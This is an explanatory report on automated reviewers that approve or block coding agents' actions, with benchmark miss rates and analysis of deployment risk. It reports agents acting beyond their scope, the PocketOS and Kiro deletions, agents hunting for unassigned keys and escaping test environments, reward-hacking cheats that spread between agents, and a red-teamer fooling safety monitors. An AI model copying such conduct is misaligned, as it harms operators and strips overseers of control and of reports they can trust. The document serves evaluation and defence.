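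So part of the 81% comes from which actions auto mode reviews. The problem was worst in the file clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing the files that recorded which items existed. A missing command is a quirk of the test environment, but agents do try other methods when one is blocked, and Anthropic's exemption for project edits leaves this method available.

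Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, applied a still stricter standard by judging each action on whether the task needed it. They took 97 ordinary tasks and generated thousands of actions that the tasks didn't require. In one task, the agent has to change a standing payment after a landlord gives notice of a rent increase. Checking the account balance isn't necessary, so a system that allows it loses marks, though few users would mind. To reflect this, they gave an irreversible action involving money or another person 27 times the weight of a harmless read.

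By that measure, auto mode allowed 30% of what the tasks didn't need, compared with 8% to 13% for four research systems in their standard form. But it also refused the fewest actions that the agent was entitled to take, at most 2.5%, compared with 5% to 40% for the other systems. Anthropic designed auto mode to stop destructive actions and leaks, not to hold an agent to the minimum its task requires, so an organisation that wants least privilege has to get it by limiting access.

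### 128 vague tasks

Yang and colleagues used the AmPermBench tasks to find out why reviewers do so badly on them. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each attempted all 128 tasks in a fresh environment, while software between the agent and its reviewer recorded every proposed action and every decision. An answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to change in each task.

The reviewers barely distinguished permitted actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the permitted ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

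These results can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed. Claude Code proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex proposed 84. Yang and colleagues also made Codex ask for approval of changes inside its sandbox, which it normally makes without review. A reviewer's answers can also change between runs. Over three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

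The agents rarely proposed anything out of scope when the user named the object to change. They did so much more often when the user gave only a range of tickets (numbered entries in a work-tracking system). When the request gave a range of tickets and didn't include the word "my", Codex proposed something out of scope in 75% of tasks, and the other two agents did so in 31%.

Yang and colleagues then had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again, without running them, and changed one thing at a time, starting with the model. A stronger model didn't reduce misses in Codex, which rose from 77 to 82 of 84, or in Qwen Code, which rose from 25 to 26 of 35. The drop in Claude Code's misses, described earlier, came entirely from the stronger model's refusals to answer.

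More information didn't help either. Nine models reviewed the same actions under a common procedure and together missed 58%. Adding the results of earlier commands raised this to 62%. Adding each object's current owner and status brought it back to 59%.

The explanation is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. These rules were in the answer key, but the reviewer had no way to find them. Telling a reviewer that an object belongs to someone else doesn't help unless the reviewer also has a rule that makes ownership relevant.

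### Whose artifacts?

Experiments leave behind files called artifacts, such as saved results. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale artifacts for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes to delete some that belong to another user, and the reviewer approves. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own artifacts, so the approval counts as a miss.

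Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to the request stating the scope. For a task like this one, the sentence would limit deletion to artifacts in the development environment that belong to the user, Alex, and to one named part of the software. When the request included the ownership restriction, the reviewer blocked the same deletion.

Whether the original approval was a mistake is debatable. The request didn't rule out the deletion, and a person reading it might well have approved the deletion too. But Anthropic instructs its own reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, and here the agent chose which artifacts to delete. A reviewer that consistently followed this instruction would have stopped this deletion and many of the legitimate deletions, because the agent had chosen those in the same way.

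The person who wrote the request, however, knows whose artifacts they meant. This gives manual approval an advantage on vague requests, but not on obviously dangerous commands like those in the experiment where auto mode caught 89%. The advantage depends on the approval prompt showing who owns the files and on the user reading it. None of these studies gave the AmPermBench tasks to human approvers, so we don't know how large the advantage is.

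Eight such sentences covered all 128 tasks. The next table shows how the products' own reviewers judged the recorded actions with and without these sentences. The starting figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers judged the actions again.

| Reviewer | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
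|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and wrong blocks usually trade off against each other, but here both fell, because the reviewers finally had a basis for telling the actions apart. (For Codex the fall in wrong blocks could still be chance.)

The effect on the agents was even larger. When they received the same sentences and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept attempting other writes that its reviewer refused. When Qu and colleagues instead removed the sentence stating what the user had agreed to, the rate at which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

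A company shouldn't expect results this good from its own rules. Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. They didn't test rules with gaps or errors, and a real policy will have both.

### Errors that remained

Even with perfect rules, reviewers made some errors, often because they lacked a fact needed to apply a rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and neither Claude Code's reviewer nor Qwen Code's reads the earlier output that shows who owns the job. Under the common procedure, a reviewer given the rules still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. Adding the earlier output cut that to 4%.

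Across all the tasks, the models' combined miss rate fell from 58% to 9% with the rules alone, and to 2% with both the rules and the output of earlier commands. The output did not help without the rules. Anthropic withholds such output from its reviewer because strangers may have written parts of it, so these results strengthen the case for having trusted software identify a job's owner to the reviewer instead.

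Codex's reviewer made a more surprising error. It rates each action separately for authorisation and for risk. In one run with the scope stated, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its written reason mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

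The reviewer identified the action as unauthorised by the user but allowed it because it would do little damage. That fits OpenAI's aim of stopping serious harm and may suit someone working alone, but it is a poor rule for a shared system. If an agent cancels a colleague's job, the colleague can restart it but will still want to know why the agent was allowed to touch it. If an organisation wants ownership to determine whether an action is allowed, it has to say so, and the product has to block actions on that ground alone.

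### The same command, permitted or forbidden

AmPermBench deliberately leaves permissions unclear, so it can't show how well a reviewer applies clear ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this better by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while an agent's delegated authority is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Each of the paper's 50 scenarios has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, which three security experts labelled independently. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the versions wrong.

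Two of the eight reviewers tested, a mid-sized Qwen model and an open safety model from OpenAI, got all 160 test cases right. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Its developers built it to detect harmful content, which the text of a refund does not contain.

This supports the conclusion from AmPermBench that a capable model can apply permissions well when it is shown them. But none of the eight is the reviewer in Claude Code or Codex, and the perfect scores didn't carry over completely to harder material. On 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, the Qwen model was right 99.1% of the time. OpenAI's model wrongly refused 174 of the 767 requests the rules permitted, in at least one case because it overlooked an indirect grant of access.

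Jing and colleagues also found that a broken reviewer can look careful. In one run, they asked a small model to fill in a structured report before deciding. None of the 80 forbidden actions got through, but 58 were stopped only because the software couldn't read the model's answer, and just 10 of the 80 permitted actions went ahead. When the researchers forced the answers into a readable format, the model still stopped every forbidden action and let 71 permitted ones through. A test that counted only missed forbidden actions would have scored the two versions equally.

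Adding a second reviewer can catch requests that the first wrongly approves, but it can also block many permitted ones. Requiring OpenAI's model to agree with the Qwen model removed the Qwen model's single wrong approval in the harder set, but also blocked 171 permitted requests that the Qwen model had approved.

Sometimes the permission is the same but the command does something different from what its text suggests. *Shall We Approve?* pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe twin that has the same request and command but runs different code. A reviewer that reads only the conversation has to treat both alike. The researchers' own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and the agent still did harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewer what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks,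 and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins.

This method works well for local files. It can't undo a deletion on a shared server, so the researchers cut off network access during the trial run.

The same study shows how much the choice of tasks can change a result. When Claude Code's auto mode used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, the agent still did harm in 62.7% of the tasks with hidden dangers, but in 14.8% of 682 tasks from another test. Most of that gap comes from the tasks themselves, because without a reviewer the agent did harm in 71.6% of the first set and 19.7% of the second. The harm rate depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful as well as how often the reviewer misses it.

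### Tests with an attacker

Attackers change their methods in response to a defence, so a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode over two weeks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks. Of these, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the ones its earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. That is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't just patched particular attacks. The attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the company warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

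In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, an outside company called Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models running in auto mode. All 720 attempts against each model failed. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review succeeded.

This result is weak evidence that auto mode works. Even without it, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. Ten attempts at one scenario are also much less informative than ten different scenarios. If each of the 72 scenarios is counted once, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current one. Rehberger reported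 his successful attack on auto mode only weeks later.

OpenAI's 99.3% has the same limitation, since Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers could still mislead its reviewer.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Even a low false-block rate produces a lot of false alarms if nearly every action is harmless. Suppose an organisation's agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the reviewer performs as auto mode did in Anthropic's March test:

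- Dangerous actions blocked: 10 × 83% ≈ 8
- Dangerous actions allowed: 10 × 17% ≈ 2
- Permitted actions blocked: 99,990 × 0.4% ≈ 400

If agents attempt 10 dangerous actions, the reviewer blocks about 408 actions, of which only 8, or 2%, are dangerous. The figure of 10 is invented, since Anthropic hasn't published how often its agents attempt something dangerous. If there were 100 dangerous actions, about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous.

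Whether 400 false alarms matter depends on who deals with them. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way, so a false alarm does little harm. If each block went to a person instead, that person would see about 50 alarms for every real danger and would soon expect them all to be false. A security team reading the log of refusals would have the same problem.

A stricter reviewer would make this much worse. In this example, auto mode's first stage alone, which misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 8.5% of safe ones, would stop about 9 dangerous actions instead of 8, but it would also wrongly block about 8,100 more safe ones.

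The example also suggests that AmPermBench is unlike most real work. If auto mode wrongly blocked 37% of permitted actions in ordinary use, almost every long session would include a refusal, but only about 10% of sessions at Gusto did. The high miss rates are therefore better treated as a warning about vague requests on shared systems than as a forecast for a programmer working in their own project.

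### Stating the permissions

A reviewer can enforce only the permissions that someone has stated. Anthropic's auto mode has more than twenty built-in rules for all customers against things like leaking data or disabling logs, so it can stop an agent from publishing a company's passwords even if the company has written no policy. But Anthropic can't know who owns a job on a customer's cluster, or which of two similarly named databases is live, so the organisation has to supply that information.

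The wording of the policy also affects the results. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), clearer policy boundaries raised one reviewer model's detection of violations from 86.4% to 98.5% and cut its false alarms from 1.12% to 0.37%. With the clearer boundaries, ten other models also caught more than 95% of violations, but another caught only 65.5%.

It may be enough for an organisation to tell an agent what to check, without writing down every fact that a decision depends on. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as paying an invoice to a new recipient, where company policy required them to establish permission before opening a confidential record. On 12 such tasks, four models succeeded between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time. When they were told which checks to make, but not what they would find, they succeeded at least 97% of the time.

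Zhao and Lin tested agents, not reviewers. To enforce such a rule, a reviewer would also need the result of the check, which auto mode's reviewer wouldn't normally see. The payment software could supply that result.

For shared systems, a sensible starting rule is that an agent may delete or stop only what its user created, unless the user names the object. This rule would settle the artifact example and the colleague's branch. It would also block some legitimate work, such as clearing up after someone who has left the company, until the user named what to delete.

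The rules will never be complete, because people don't write down what seems obvious to them. If nobody has recorded that the payroll software reads an old table once a month, a reviewer has no reason to stop an agent from deleting that table. The organisation then depends on someone remembering, on the agent being unable to delete tables, or on a backup.

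## Does wider use stay safe when guardrails fail?

Every automated reviewer lets some dangerous actions through. The number depends on how much agents do and how risky their work is, as well as on the reviewer:

Expected missed actions = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate

Suppose again that an organisation's agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. If the organisation's staff missed the same share, they would let through eight or nine of the 10. Auto mode missed 116 of the same commands, or 11.0%, so it would let through about one.

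### How much growth uses up the gain

The organisation would lose this gain if its agents attempted 78 dangerous actions instead of 10, because 910 ÷ 116 is about 7.8. Growth on that scale is quite possible. If three times as many people use agents, each for twice as long, the agents take six times as many actions. If the share of dangerous actions also rises by half, because some of the new work involves live systems, the agents attempt nine times as many dangerous actions, and the organisation has more accidents than it had when people were clicking through prompts.

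Records of real use suggest less room for wider use than the experiment does. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic analysed, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, a gain that disappears once the number of flagged sessions grows about 2.6-fold. An agent that runs around the clock instead of only during its user's eight-hour day has three times as long to do damage. That alone could cancel the gain by the flagged-session figure, but would still leave plenty of it by the experiment's figure.

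Existing users may increase their use by much less than this. Anthropic's customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts rose by the same proportion, both figures would leave ample room. But pull requests measure the work people ship rather than what their agents attempt, and the 25% rise doesn't include people who are new to agents.

Neither 7.8 nor 2.6 is a safe limit for planning. The experiment compares auto mode with testers who had nothing to lose, and the gain shrinks quickly if staff are more careful than those testers. The table keeps auto mode's miss rate at 11% and changes only how much people catch. The table is a rough guide because the studies used different commands.

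| Dangerous commands people catch | Growth in dangerous attempts that uses up the gain |
|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 7.8-fold |
| 50% (invented) | 4.5-fold |
| 75.8% (Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, best prompt) | 2.2-fold |
| 88% (scalex.dev's players, obviously destructive commands) | 1.1-fold |

The 2.6 is uncertain for a different reason: shares of flagged sessions don't show how much harm each mode did overall.

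Both ratios also assume that the organisation already used agents with manual approval. When Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, many of them presumably had no agent before. Any harm their agents do is therefore additional, because there were no earlier accidents for a better reviewer to reduce. Garner may reasonably think the agents' work is worth that harm, but a comparison with careless approvers doesn't help it decide.

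No such ratio exists for vague requests, because nobody has given people and an automated reviewer the same cases. The reviewer's miss rate still limits how much use can grow before the safety gain is lost. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode missed 81% of out-of-scope actions. Even if people had missed all of them, growth of about 23% would have cancelled the gain, and people who caught more than a fifth would have done better than auto mode. With the 54% miss rate that Yang and colleagues measured later, use could grow to at most about 1.9 times its original level before the gain was lost.

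An organisation whose staff make many vague requests on shared systems would therefore do better to reduce the number of dangerous attempts. Yang and colleagues eliminated them in their tests by stating the scope in each request.

### What the average leaves out

Wider use often means connecting agents to payments, customer records and live systems, where each missed action can do far more damage. An organisation could cut its missed actions from twenty to ten and still lose more, if the original twenty deleted only scratch files and one of the new ten deletes a customer database.

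The average number of accidents also doesn't show whether they happen together. Suppose 100 teams each face the same kind of dangerous action once. If each team has a different reviewer, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the action, about ten teams will have an accident, and almost never more than twenty. Now suppose all 100 teams share one reviewer, and there is a 10% chance that it always misses this kind of action. The average is still ten accidents, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance that all 100 teams have one, perhaps in the same week. A company with enough staff to repair ten databases may not be able to repair 100 at once.

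Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Claude Code's reviewer missed a different number each time Yang and colleagues repeated the same cases, so its mistakes are partly random. Sharing a reviewer also means that one correction protects every team at once, but someone has to notice the fault first. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated check connected with chemical and biological risks.

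A guardrail may also make people less careful. Suppose careless approvers let 20 dangerous actions through, and colleagues who check the finished work find and repair the damage from 60% of them, leaving eight unrepaired. The company then installs an automated reviewer that lets only 10 through, but colleagues now assume that it has dealt with the problems and find only 20%, so eight are still left unrepaired.

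There is no direct evidence that automated reviewers have this effect on agents' users. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes two studies that offer indirect evidence. In one, people accepted an AI's output with little scrutiny and more confidence, even when it was wrong. In the other, managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. An organisation could check for the effect by comparing how many faults its code reviewers find before and after it turns on auto mode.

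### Cheating that spreads between agents

One mistake can lead an agent to make others, but the calculation so far treats each dangerous action as a separate event. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. When agents work in teams, one agent's bad action can also influence the others.

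*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

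The figures below come from separate experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an automatic check had accepted | 94% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's shared record went on to cheat. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a low miss rate. A block stops one action, but if other agents can still read the attempt, they can learn from it how to do the same.

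Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether a check had accepted it. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after three rounds was 12%.

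Warnings worked much less well once a check had accepted the cheat. In a team chat, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. So correcting a reviewer's mistake afterwards helps, but doesn't fully undo its effect on agents.

These experiments probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. In most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, and cheating was the only way to pass. All the tasks were programming problems, and tailoring code to a test is far less serious than deleting a database. The networks' agents also stopped cheating on their second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. However, Vaid cites other research in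 which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

An agent can also discover a cheat that nobody planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents writing mathematical proofs, which an automatic checker graded. The checker blocked only four commands. One agent found that another command could redefine a theorem's symbols, making an unproven statement trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Because every agent relied on the same checker, one gap in its list of blocked commands let any of them use the cheat.

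It is still unclear how strongly bad behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from one another on a message board. It notes that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged an existing tendency.

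A company that runs teams of agents can take some easy precautions. It can keep rejected work out of shared records, although Vaid hasn't yet tested whether this stops the spread. It can also start each new task in a fresh conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

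### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. When it found login details that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

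Nobody had given the agent a key for this, so it searched for one and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage its web addresses, and Crane didn't know the key could also delete live data.

Most of the protection consisted of written instructions. Both the project's own rules and Cursor's barred the agent from taking destructive steps unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those rules. Railway did have a real safeguard, which gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent used an older programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately.

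The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. Someone who read it before it ran would have seen a deletion that nobody had requested, which is reason enough to refuse. They couldn't have told from the command that the volume held the live database. Watching the agent work didn't help. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer as it happened and then began getting texts because systems were going down.

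Auto mode wasn't involved, since Cursor is a different product. Auto mode's reviewer might well have blocked the command, because it treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised. A key with fewer powers would have been a surer defence. Crane says Railway didn't offer one. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which is that narrower keys existed but the process for creating a key didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. On either account, a key meant for web addresses could delete a database.

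Recovery eventually went well, but it started badly. Railway stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

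Wider use could stay safe when guardrails fail. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used. PocketOS's customers still lost a working Saturday because nobody knew quickly enough what could be recovered.

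### Amazon's disputed outage

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about an incident in December 2025. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting interruption to a system that customers used lasted 13 hours.

Amazon says the interruption was brief and blames "user error", meaning a role with the wrong permissions. It says the incident affected one tool, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, replies that the tool went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China operation, so "one of 39" understates the outage.

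The two explanations are compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and the agent apparently chose to do it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage. But that is a reason to give agents narrow roles, because an agent may try things that nobody using the role had thought of.

As a guardrail, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and users configure what it may do, according to a spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask, and Amazon's statement is consistent with both. If the request did describe deleting and recreating a live environment, a colleague had good reason to ask what depended on it.

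Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, even though it sells agents and gains from their wider use. Quinn doubts that this remedy will last, because it requires experienced engineers and Amazon has laid off thousands of employees.

A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned failures on Amazon's shopping site. According to Quinn, Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool, and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from outdated internal documents. A person made the change deliberately and with permission, so neither a permission prompt nor a filter for hidden instructions had anything obvious to catch. A colleague who knew the documents were old might have noticed the error. Quinn attributes the damage to a lack of safeguards to contain one person's mistake.

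### Escapes from test environments

In July 2026, TechTarget reports, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. The test was a cybersecurity challenge, so the developers had allowed hacking inside the environment and relied on its isolation to contain it. The models got out by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about, so no list of known weaknesses would have included it. A person reading each command might have spotted the first contact with an outside system.

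Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of the incidents had gone undetected for months.

Tests of hacking ability are a poor guide to how an agent will handle an accountant's spreadsheets. But the delay in detection matters to every organisation that counts its agents' accidents. If a company with Anthropic's expertise can overlook an intrusion for months, a company with no recorded accidents may have had some that it hasn't found yet.

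### The accidents that didn't happen

By contrast, Anthropic says auto mode stopped three actions inside the company: the public upload, the mass shutdown of training jobs and the overly powerful billing role. After each refusal, Claude found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user.

Shutting down the training jobs would clearly have been expensive. The administrative role might have caused no harm unless someone later misused it. A refused action would not always have caused as much harm as a real accident, so counting refusals would exaggerate what the reviewer achieves.

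Anthropic also chose these cases itself, and published no matching list of harmful actions that auto mode had allowed. Reports of accidents are selective too. PocketOS became famous because its founder wrote about its accident within two days, but companies that quietly restore a database from a backup, or don't want their customers to know, stay out of the news. An organisation can't use either Anthropic's cases or accident reports to estimate how often agents cause harm.

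Anthropic could make its near misses more informative by publishing every serious one from a fixed period, along with the accidents from that period. People who didn't know the reviewer's decision could judge how much harm each action would have done.

### An outside check on Anthropic's monitoring

Much of the evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has examined a related safeguard, the software that monitors Anthropic's own agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very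 hard to do what the researcher did.

METR's later review was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the monitoring covers only part of the company's internal use, and that people review about 50 cases a week.

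These doubts matter for the plan to leave agents running for longer. If agents are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, each more capable model removes some of that safety, and those are the models people will want to leave running overnight. The doubts don't give a miss rate for auto mode, which checks actions before they run and mostly deals with mistakes.

The review is limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. About two weeks later, Anthropic was less open with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that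 this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check them.

Few customers could negotiate even this much access. They can, however, test a reviewer on their own systems.

### When wider use is defensible

An organisation can justify giving agents to more people if it measures what its reviewer misses, keeps the agents' actions reversible, has practised recovering from a bad action, and expands access in stages.

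Reading a random sample of allowed actions is a poor way to measure misses, because dangerous ones are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, auto mode's March miss rate would let about two dangerous actions through. Checking 1,000 allowed actions at random would give about a 2% chance of finding either. It is far more efficient to plant dangerous requests, without letting them run, and count how many the reviewer stops. If it stops 95 of 100, its true miss rate on requests like those is probably between 2% and 11%.

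The planted requests should include mistakes that only this organisation would recognise, such as cancelling a colleague's job or deleting an old table that the payroll software still reads. The organisation should also count the dangerous actions its agents attempt in normal use, since the break-even calculation depends on that number. Both measurements go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

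Reversible actions need an undo window long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS, because Crane knew within minutes. But his database disappeared on a Friday afternoon. If a company closes for the weekend while its agents keep running, a 48-hour window starting then would end on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back at work. A week would be safer, and storing deleted files for a week is usually cheap.

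Testing recovery means restoring a real backup on a separate system and timing how long it takes. PocketOS learned where its backups were stored only after it needed them. The test should also confirm that none of the agents' keys, including any left in old files, can delete the backup. Some companies may find they have no backup to restore. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

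Expanding in stages limits how many teams a shared fault can reach. A company might start with a tenth of its teams and try each new version of the reviewer on them first, if the supplier lets customers hold back updates. A pilot without incidents is only weak evidence about rare disasters. If 1,000 sessions pass without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or about 300 harmful sessions in the next 100,000. Before expanding, the company should therefore check the results of the planted tests and the number of dangerous attempts, as well as whether anything has gone wrong.

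The online shop could meet these conditions for its refunds. It can plant false claims to test the reviewer, its daily cap limits the loss to $1,000, and it can add one type of complaint at a time. A clinic that wants its agent to email medical records can test the reviewer just as thoroughly, but it can't retrieve a record from a stranger's inbox. It would do better to let the agent prepare the emails and have staff check each address before sending.
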